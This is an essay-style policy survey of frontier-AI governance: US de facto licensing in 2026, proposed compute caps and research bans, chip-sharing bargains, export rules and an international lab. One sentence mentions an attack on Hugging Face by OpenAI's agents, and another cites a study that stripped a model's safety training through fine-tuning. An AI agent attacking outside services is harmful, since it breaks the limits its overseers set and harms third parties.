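OpenAI did not legally need a licence to release GPT-5.6, but it waited until officials agreed, having just watched the government force a rival's models off the market. Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the arrangement was voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of politics, had already reached much the same conclusion.

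The practice resembles licensing in its effects but lacks most of licensing's safeguards. Congress never voted for it. The tests are secret, and the government negotiated its conditions with Anthropic in private, so the next developer cannot know what it has to do. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called the system "almost vibes-based". The government reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August, but did not publish it.

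Conner accepted that the government might have had good reasons to restrict Mythos, and that another administration might have done the same. He objected to the lack of limits on the government's power. A president could delay one company's model and approve a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election. The critics of 2023 had mostly feared the opposite, that AI companies would control their regulator. An independent agency of the kind Blumenthal and Hawley wanted would offer some protection against a president misusing this power. Conner wanted Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, but with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supported a power to block unsafe models, as long as a law made the process fair and open.

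US law limits what a president can do alone. The legal journal Just Security argued that the June order could not have created a compulsory licence without support from an existing law or a new one from Congress. The Commerce Department already had power under export control laws, but the Atlantic Council thought it poorly suited to the purpose. Export controls normally target particular uses, such as building a weapon, whereas this one barred all foreigners from an entire service.

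A law passed by Congress might still conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court accepted film licensing only if the censor had to prove its case, act quickly and submit to a prompt court decision. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that nobody yet knows whether a model's parameters count as speech, but that a licensing law should include First Amendment protections anyway.

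The June controls also did little to encourage better regulation abroad. Under jurisdictional certification, a country can regain access by improving its laws. The Commerce Department instead excluded all foreigners, whatever rules their countries had, so no government could restore its citizens' access by regulating better. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear whether the unpublished framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose the chance to test American models before release.

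## Limits on the computing power used for training

A compute cap bars everyone from training a model with more than a set amount of compute, however careful they are, whereas a licensing system lets a developer build a more powerful model if it satisfies the regulator. People who propose caps doubt that a regulator could judge whether a superintelligence was safe, because nobody yet knows how to make one safe. They limit compute instead of abilities because a developer can estimate compute before training but can test a model's abilities only afterwards, when a dangerous model may already exist.

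### A six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the leading developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit how well developers followed them. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

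The signatories wanted AI research to continue, with laboratories working to make existing systems safer and more reliable. They pointed out that society had held back other technologies, such as human cloning. They also quoted OpenAI's view that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit how fast they increased their compute, and wrote that this point had come.

The signatories called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but they did not define power. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That figure could have served as a limit, but OpenAI had not published it. The signatories also did not explain how anyone would check that laboratories had stopped, and no leading company paused. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligence for two decades, thought six months was far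 too short and called for a worldwide ban that states would uphold by force if necessary.

### Four plans with numerical limits

Andrea Miotti and colleagues set out a phased plan in *A Narrow Path*, first published in 2024. Countries would first pass laws strong enough to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep rivalry between states, or a rogue developer, from undoing those laws. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from ControlAI, the campaign group Miotti runs, describes the licences that would apply to AI not covered by the ban. Developers would need a licence for large training runs, data centres would need one for fast hardware, and companies would need one for any application that made a licensed model more capable.

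The regulator could forbid even a model trained with very little compute. ControlAI wants to outlaw AIs that surpass people at general tasks, improve other AIs or can break out of their computing environment. It also wants to outlaw any AI whose developer cannot make a robust argument that the AI will not use its dangerous abilities. The regulator could delete an offending system and have its developer prosecuted.

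Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, thought *A Narrow Path* would work but would need even more political will than his own plan, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). To prevent superintelligence, his plan proposed limiting both the total compute that goes into a model and the speed at which it runs. He conceded that a cap would have to be quite low to prevent AGI, so he relied there on licences and on strict liability, under which developers pay for any harm their system does even if nobody can prove negligence. The United States would begin by asking companies to stop the largest training runs, and could lift this pause if other countries refused to follow. It would then negotiate a treaty with China and any other country that makes advanced chips.

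The "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* depends on three kinds of control:

- Chips would have built-in limits. One type would stop working unless its owner renewed a licence, and another could connect only to a fixed group of chips.
- A global registry would track chips, and sellers would have to check who was buying them.
- Governments would restrict exports and set quotas for chip production.

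The paper compares enforcing these limits to collecting taxes. Employers deduct tax before they pay wages, and auditors later look for unpaid tax. Similarly, chips with a built-in limit would block most violations, and inspectors would look for the rest.

The strictest limits come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which estimates that the largest training run it would allow costs about a million dollars. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the advance of AI, possibly for decades. Medium-sized training runs would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only methods on an approved list. People could keep using existing models,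 and the coalition could exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, collected the limits in these four plans.

| | Training run banned above | Hardware speed banned above | Oversight of training begins at | Oversight of hardware begins at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
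| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Pause button | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not set | Not set | Not set |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model | Not set | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100 chips |

Oversight means licensing in the first two plans and monitoring in the last. The pause-button paper gives 10²⁵ FLOP only as an example of a threshold for closer scrutiny, but Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, lists it as the threshold for a ban.

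GPT-4 would have been legal under the first two plans and illegal under the other two. The limits in the proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because the bans are meant to do different things. Aguirre's cap is a backstop to licensing and liability, and no developer had trained a model with that much compute when he proposed it. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop progress well before AI became dangerous, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above their limit. As a precedent for setting a limit below the current maximum, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made navies scrap ships they had already built.

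Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It admits that its own proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a gamble, since that much compute might be enough. The limit is a tenth of the threshold for the EU's extra duties, so a reader of the institute's post warned that policymakers might dismiss it as extreme.

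### How speed and total compute are related

A limit on hardware speed also limits training, because developers will wait only so long for a training run to finish. The largest group of chips that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored is 16 H100s. Each has a top speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so at 40% of that speed the group would perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. It would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring would begin, and about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which would be banned.

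Scher and colleagues give shorter times, about a week and two years. They assume the chips run at 50% of their top speed and use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers in the first calculation. By either calculation, someone with half a million dollars' worth of chips could secretly train a model that should have been monitored, but would find it hard to train a banned one.

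Aguirre proposed limiting training to 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed of running models to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. He intended the speed limit, which does not apply to training, to keep an AI from working too fast for people to supervise. Hardware training a model at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100s, would reach the training limit in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

In *A Narrow Path*, by contrast, the speed limit would keep developers well below the limit on total compute unless they linked several data centres. At 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes more than three years even with the hardware always at full speed. In six months, a single data centre could reach only about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

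### What weakens a fixed cap

Better algorithms weaken a cap the most. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in a little more than six years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP today. The strictest cap in the table would then allow models as capable as those the loosest cap allows now. After four years of such progress, the 16 unmonitored chips that would need five years for a banned run today could match its result in about 23 days.

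Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks recent progress has been much faster than the estimate. Aguirre also noted that the hardware cost of a given level of performance had been falling by about 30% a year, so the cluster needed to break a cap gets cheaper and easier to hide.

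Another weakness is that developers can make a finished model more capable with far less compute than they used to create it, and anyone can download many of the large models that already exist. Scher and colleagues would therefore limit further training of those models to 10²³ FLOP. But a developer might try to get around a limit on single runs by doing several in a row, or by training a small model on the answers of a large one. Aguirre's accounting rules address both methods by including in a model's total all its later training and the compute used for any model whose answers it learned from.

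Developers can also use more computing power each time a model answers a question. Since OpenAI's o-series of 2024, they have improved answers by letting models work for longer, which a cap on training does not prevent. Aguirre's speed limit would restrict this. Scher and colleagues would let existing models keep running, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. They warned that once AIs could do such research, governments would also have to control how people used them, which would be more intrusive. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown partly in response to AIs doing this research, so an agreement signed now might already need those controls.

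Finally, a developer can spread a training run over many small sites. Training usually requires very fast connections between chips, but newer methods need less communication. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that these methods could let developers train on scattered hardware, even consumer graphics cards. A group that linked 64 sites, each with 16 H100s, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four weeks if the slow connections didn't delay training. This would be illegal under the draft treaty, which counts chips that work together as a single cluster, but inspectors would have to discover that 64 small and apparently unrelated sites were one project.

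### Lowering the limit every year

The cap could be lowered as algorithms improve. The pause-button paper suggests that a panel of experts revise it regularly, using broad tests of ability. If a new model did as well as the previous best with half the compute, the panel would know that the cap had become too loose. The tests would only need to measure how much ability developers were getting from a given amount of compute, not detect every danger.

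Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap, or raise it if developers could prove their systems were safe. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, the head of the coalition's technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it, so either country could keep an outdated limit in force.

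As the cap falls, it also affects more people. If the limit on unmonitored clusters shrank to a third each year, it would fall from 16 chips to five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Small sites are also harder for inspectors to find. One reader of the institute's post thought that 10²⁰ FLOP, about 28 hours on a single H100, might be enough for superintelligence, in which case no cap could be low enough to work.

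Lawyers have noticed a similar problem with milder rules. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that legal definitions based on training compute may not last, because developers keep finding ways to train good models with less. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested regulating companies instead of models, for example once their yearly spending on AI research or compute passes a set amount. A company could not escape such a rule by training more efficiently or by shifting compute from training models to running them. But it would miss a small group with a clever algorithm, the kind of developer a falling cap is meant to catch.

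### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would also try to stop the algorithms from improving. Their treaty restricts four kinds of work:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train models across scattered sites, or to get round the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must ban. Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

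The paper calls research bans "controversial and normally a bad idea", but says there is no alternative. If governments limit only compute, AI will continue to improve through better algorithms. A completely different way of building AI might also need so little compute that no cap would affect it.

The proposal would greatly restrict scientific freedom. States would have to stop anyone from funding, publishing, teaching or supervising banned work. A professor who showed students how to train general models with a tenth of the compute could be breaking the law, even though the same method would make AI affordable for universities and small companies. Officials would interview researchers and track where they worked, and some organisations would have American and Chinese auditors on site. A footnote suggests that governments consider treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence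 as a crime against humanity.

The number of people affected depends on how broadly officials define the field. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the most relevant chip companies have about a million employees. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers would be the hardest to find.

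Governments have restricted research before, with mixed results. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. In 1979 officials tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. They dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy violates the First Amendment. The United States also controlled cryptography as a munition until 1996. In the most encouraging precedent, biologists meeting at Asilomar in 1975 voluntarily agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But there were few of them, and they had less to lose than AI companies do today.

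### Whether a cap is worth its costs

Scher and colleagues list the downsides of their treaty. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might leak secrets. They accept these downsides because many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and no other industry is allowed to take risks nearly that large. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 10,000, or that safety research will soon succeed, could reject the treaty because of the same downsides.

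Critics also argue that strict controls are dangerous in themselves. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* accepts some export controls and checks on chip buyers, but warns that the risks grow as controls become more severe. A government that can switch off every large data centre and monitor researchers could use these powers against its opponents. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. Their argument is strong if superintelligence is near, but if it is not, governments would be monitoring researchers to prevent a danger that is still hypothetical.

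A cap also has to apply in every country capable of exceeding it. Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The blogger starship006 (2024) thought the measures in *A Narrow Path* would be costly and unpopular even within a single country.

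Supporters of prohibition became more insistent in 2026. In September, Miotti argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should not wait for "another warning shot". The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents two months earlier strengthens the case for controlling powerful AI, but it does not help decide whether the limit should be 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

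Others wanted to slow development without banning it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on an essay by six forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who had worked on *AI 2027*. They wanted to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year, to give society time to solve the problems it would bring. A cap on computing power that governments raised slowly could do this, though better algorithms would still speed up development unless governments allowed for them when setting the cap.

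*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes a more modest case for "building the brakes", so that governments could stop development if they found stronger evidence of danger. This should appeal to people who oppose a ban today but can imagine wanting one. Scher and colleagues expect that one of these brakes, chips secure enough for rival states to monitor remotely, will need another two to five years of development. Until then, a government that decided to stop would have to station inspectors in data centres or switch the chips off.

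## Sharing chips and AI services in return for restraint

A worldwide cap on training would require most countries to give up a technology they have never had, while the leading countries kept the models they had already built. Several authors therefore proposed that governments receive chips, computing time, access to models or a share of the income in return for limiting frontier development or giving it up. The idea comes from nuclear energy, where governments have made similar trades since the 1950s.

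### The nuclear bargain

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that nuclear technology should serve medicine, farming and power generation. He proposed that governments give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful use. The speech led to the founding of the IAEA four years later.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and agreed to let the IAEA inspect their civilian nuclear sites. In return, they were promised "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers agreed to negotiate towards disarmament.

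The non-nuclear states received a good deal of technology, including research reactors, training and radiation equipment for hospitals. But only about 30 countries generate nuclear power, and the nuclear-armed states still have thousands of warheads. Governments mostly sold reactors and fuel to one another directly, and the IAEA's own fuel bank, in Kazakhstan, received its first uranium only in 2019. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, concedes that some people in poorer countries think programmes like the IAEA's have fallen short of their aims.

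The suppliers also had regrets. Canada gave India a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear explosion. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### What a country could receive

The benefits that could be offered in return for restraint differ in how much they help a country build its own frontier models and in how easily the supplier can take them back.

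| Payment | What the country can do with it | What the supplier can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Spend it on anything | Future payments |
| Use of a finished model over the internet | Use the model, and perhaps adapt it | All access, at once |
| Time on a shared or rented computer | Train and run models up to its allowance | All unused time |
| Chips | Train and run anything, unless the chips have built-in limits | Future deliveries |
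| A copy of a model's parameters | Run, change and copy the model | Nothing |

Governments already pool computing power for researchers. EuroHPC, a partnership of the European Commission, 35 states and three private associations, buys supercomputers and shares out time on them. Its budget for 2021 to 2027 was about €7 billion, including €2.1 billion for AI, according to *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024). Bas and Acelas doubted that European companies would train frontier models on these machines, because the largest, Jupiter, would have about a quarter of the computing power of a cluster that Elon Musk's xAI had already built, and EuroHPC's AI access scheme offered at most 20% of the time on suitable machines. They recommended that EuroHPC concentrate on small companies, researchers and auditors.

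Projects using even this modest pool could break a strict cap. A fifth of Jupiter's time, at 40% of its top speed, comes to about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, three times the estimate for training GPT-4. A project with a fiftieth of that share could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues proposed. EuroHPC's members also promise no restraint in return for their computing time. To make the pool part of a bargain, its managers would have to check what each project was training and turn away countries that broke the rules.

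Access to finished models is easier to control. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, in which governments and companies would buy or develop advanced models for countries that the market serves badly. For example, a company might neglect a language with few speakers, charge more than a poor country's hospitals could pay, or refuse local developers the deep access they need. One precedent is Gavi, an alliance that negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for low-income countries.

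Ho and colleagues suggested, more speculatively, that the Collaborative could offer membership to governments that agreed to regulate AI more strictly or limit its military use. Members would also have less to fear from falling behind in a race, since they would be assured some access to powerful AI whoever won. In the 2013 race model, this assurance would lower enmity and make it safer for the leader to take precautions.

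But access to a model is of little use without reliable internet, trained staff and local businesses that can build on it. Ho and colleagues doubted that the Collaborative would help poor countries more than other kinds of development aid would. If they are right, the Collaborative would also be a weak reward for restraint.

### Chips for countries that accept safeguards

O'Keefe, who also led the work on *The Windfall Clause*, proposed an agreement whose members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep advanced chips and dangerous models from countries that stayed out. The shared benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation, and the export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting them. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

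O'Keefe's founding members would be the United States and its democratic allies, which together contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. They could start with an export control club like COCOM, through which Western countries restricted sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. O'Keefe wanted formal procedures to restrain the strongest members from acting alone. He also wanted the countries that would receive the benefits to take the lead in designing them, and suggested options such as cheap access to models, help in adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training and cash.

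In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposed a narrower measure, the Secure Chips Agreement, which would ban the sale of advanced chips to uncertified countries. He modelled it on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids members to export nuclear material or processing equipment for use outside IAEA safeguards. The ban would apply only to large shipments, and a country that later met the standards could start buying again. He described the same link between safeguards and chip imports in a project that received a $15,000 grant, according to the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024).

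Belfield had three reasons to think that chips would work at least as well as uranium. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each item that nuclear suppliers control, whereas many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. The rule would affect almost no one, because only about one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip. And countries could not usefully stockpile AI chips, since each generation soon becomes outdated.

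He expected chip-producing countries to support the agreement out of self-interest. Having regulated their own developers, they would not want to supply chips to a "compute haven" that attracted business by having no rules, as tax havens attract it with low taxes. He acknowledged that excluded countries might resent the agreement as they resent the nuclear treaty, for dividing the world into those who may have a technology and those who may not. He mentioned Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many advanced chips.

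### Whether a country would join, stay out or cheat

Marenia is an invented country with cheap electricity, good universities and no chip factory. Suppose membership would bring it chips and AI services worth $2 billion a year more than it could get elsewhere, while inspections, regulation and abandoned projects would cost it $500 million a year. It would then gain $1.5 billion a year by joining.

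If Marenia stays out, it can still download open models, smuggle some chips and buy others from China. It cannot become much of a compute haven, because it has too few chips to rent out. But if a rival supplier improved its offer until membership was worth only $400 million a year more, Marenia would do better to stay out. O'Keefe warned that China might offer technology with fewer conditions, and that the agreement would have to be generous to compete.

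Marenia could also join, collect 10,000 H100 chips and then train a forbidden model. At 40% of their top speed, the chips would need about 58 days for a training run as large as GPT-4's. An inspector who came once a year could easily miss it. If Marenia thinks it has a 50% chance of being caught and losing ten years of membership, its expected loss is $7.5 billion. It will cheat if the secret model is worth more to it than that.

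A government that regards AI as one industry among many will probably keep its promise. The bargain is weakest with governments that expect AGI to give its owner military dominance, because they would value the model at far more than $7.5 billion and losing trade would not deter them.

Expulsion also works slowly. Belfield is right that Marenia's chips would fall behind. If hardware costs keep dropping by 30% a year, after four years other countries will get about four times as much computing power for the same money. But if algorithms also improve at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, Marenia's old chips will by then do work that would have taken 81 times as many chips at the start. Marenia's models would therefore become more capable even as they fell behind the frontier. Falling behind is a serious punishment in a commercial race, but it gives little protection against an ability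 that is dangerous at a fixed level, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.

Most countries could not build a frontier model anyway, so they give up little by agreeing not to, and their restraint adds little to safety. Including them is useful mainly because it keeps developers from moving there, and perhaps because it makes the rules seem fairer.

### How sharing can spread the danger

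The suppliers would be distributing the same technology they wanted to contain. O'Keefe warned that a country might leave the agreement and keep its chips or its copies of models. Ho and colleagues saw a further problem with using shared AI for protection, such as repairing weaknesses in power grids and other infrastructure. A model good enough to find those weaknesses could also help an attacker.

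One option is to give countries cloud access to chips instead of shipping them the hardware, because a provider can close an account in minutes but cannot recall chips it has shipped. Ho and colleagues would also limit access to countries that had accepted the safety rules, and exclude those likely to use AI for war.

Remote access still leaks some capability. Users can train their own models on a shared model's answers, and spies can try to steal its parameters from the servers. Helping countries adapt a model to local needs is also risky, because customising a model can undo its safety training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a commercial model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20, through the maker's own customisation service.

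A supplier can cut off a customer only if it knows who the customer is and what they are doing. This proved important after the United States stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips. The companies began renting the chips in neighbouring countries, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest chip importers. The rentals were easy to revoke in principle, but they continued for years.

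### Dependence on infrastructure that others control

Access that can be revoked is safer for the supplier because it keeps the recipient dependent. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, a country running its hospitals on one of them would have had no say, however well it regulated AI.

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that most countries already have to choose between running limited models on ordinary servers and sending their data to companies abroad. He cites research by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. They call countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North", those with chips suited only to running models the "Compute South", and those with neither the "Compute Desert". Falling prices do not remove the dependence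 on foreign companies, because a country that uses a cheap foreign model still cannot train its own.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that the US government help other countries get useful AI applications, partly so that they would want less frontier computing power of their own. Reducing that demand might slow the spread of dangerous AI, but it is what Gomes objects to.

Gomes predicts that countries denied access will turn to smugglers, unregulated providers and unmonitored tools, and points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He would let countries download open models and rely on checks built into the chips to prevent misuse. This would make those countries more independent, but the necessary hardware is not ready. He accepts that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more users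 where auditors can see them. Such an arrangement would be close to the Frontier AI Collaborative, and poorer countries would have more reason to trust it if they helped to run it.

### American rules on access to chips

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule divided countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Eighteen allies could import advanced chips almost freely. Most other countries could expect to receive licences up to a national cap, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect to be refused.

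Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes the exceptions. Each year, a buyer could import chips equivalent to up to about 1,700 H100s without those chips counting towards the cap. Approved American cloud companies could build data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation, but had to keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries.

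The rule rationed chips but offered countries little in return for restraint. A country's group depended mainly on its relations with the United States, so a government could not move to a group with better access simply by regulating frontier AI well. In May 2025, just before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The administration did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

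In the meantime, the United States relaxed some controls on chip exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export rules, had normally refused licences for advanced chips. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* introduced case-by-case review for some applications. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions, which include limiting sales to half the computing power that the supplier shipped to American customers. China did not have to restrict frontier development in return. Such sales make chips less useful as a reward, because a country that can buy them has no reason to accept safeguards to get them.

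A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers rented chips. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or about 20 other countries. The limit is equal to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the rule still lets a Chinese company rent enough computing power to train a moderately large model.

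Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to get a licence, and the rule also covers chips installed years ago if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). If a data centre will not identify its customers, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign. Revocable access needs these checks, but the rule may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised that its export rules did not cover the sale of computing time, and that Congress has not passed a bill to give BIS this power.

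The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore install chips in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian one can, which is the kind of dependence Gomes described seven months earlier. The rule threatens trade penalties against countries that tolerate evasion, but it does not offer more chips in return for regulating frontier AI. By December 2026 no government had put Chips for Peace or the Secure Chips Agreement into practice.

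### The gap between American and Chinese computing power

Any bargain over chips depends on how long the United States and its allies can control the supply. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. These companies can use more computing power than they own, because they also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot measure how much they rent unless providers identify their customers.

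Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, along with company statements and chip supply figures, to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to 81,000 H100s. That is only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even so, if Huawei's chips reached 40% of their top speed, the site could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. China is far behind in total computing power but already has enough to train models above most proposed treaty thresholds.

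Huawei will probably not replace American suppliers soon because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which gives Nvidia an advantage in total computing power of roughly 200 to 1. By 2028 Huawei's memory supply should grow, but Nvidia should use its own memory more efficiently, leaving a ratio of about 100 to 1.

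The United States and its allies could therefore offer far more hardware than China for several more years, but they have less control over finished models. In January 2025, despite the export controls, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that it said rivalled the leading American ones. A government that rejects the terms for American chips can download models like R1 without promising anything.

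## A single international laboratory

A group of proposals more ambitious than supplying other countries with chips or models would move frontier development from companies to a single laboratory run by many states, often called a "CERN for AI". If nobody else could legally build frontier models, the laboratory would have no competitors and could stop development whenever its safety research fell behind. Enforcement would also be simpler, because any frontier training run elsewhere would be a violation.

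People also use this label for a public laboratory that would work alongside the companies. The two designs can have opposite effects on a race. In the earlier example from the 2013 race model, the leading team was 0.2 ahead of its closest rival and the chance of disaster was 60%. If those two teams merged and the next rival was 0.5 behind, the merged team could choose complete safety. But if a new public laboratory came within 0.1 of the leader, the leader would cut its safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster would rise to 80%. A public laboratory far behind the leader would not affect the race in this model, though its research might still be useful.

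### The plan of 1946

The United Nations' first resolution, on 24 January 1946, created a commission on atomic energy. The US government asked a small group of consultants to work out what an international body should control. The group included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) concluded that inspection alone would probably fail. If countries could mine uranium and run their own plants for peaceful purposes, they could switch to making bombs whenever they chose, and inspectors would have to guess their intentions.

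The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and the plants that made bomb material. Countries could still do less dangerous work with small amounts of material supplied by the authority. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, named after the two officials who oversaw it, gives two reasons why ownership would make cheating easier to detect. The authority's own staff would understand the technology better than any inspection force. And if only the authority could legally mine uranium, "any visible operation by others will constitute a danger signal". The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would not gain a decisive advantage.

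Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN commission in June, made changes that EBSCO's history describes as slight, though one was important. He wanted violators punished swiftly and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto the punishment.

The plan failed because neither side would go first. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to the authority before then. Without the veto, it could also be outvoted by a UN majority friendly to the United States. Soviet diplomats proposed that countries first ban and destroy nuclear weapons, then agree on controls. In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent. Soviet scientists were already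 working on a bomb, which they tested in 1949.

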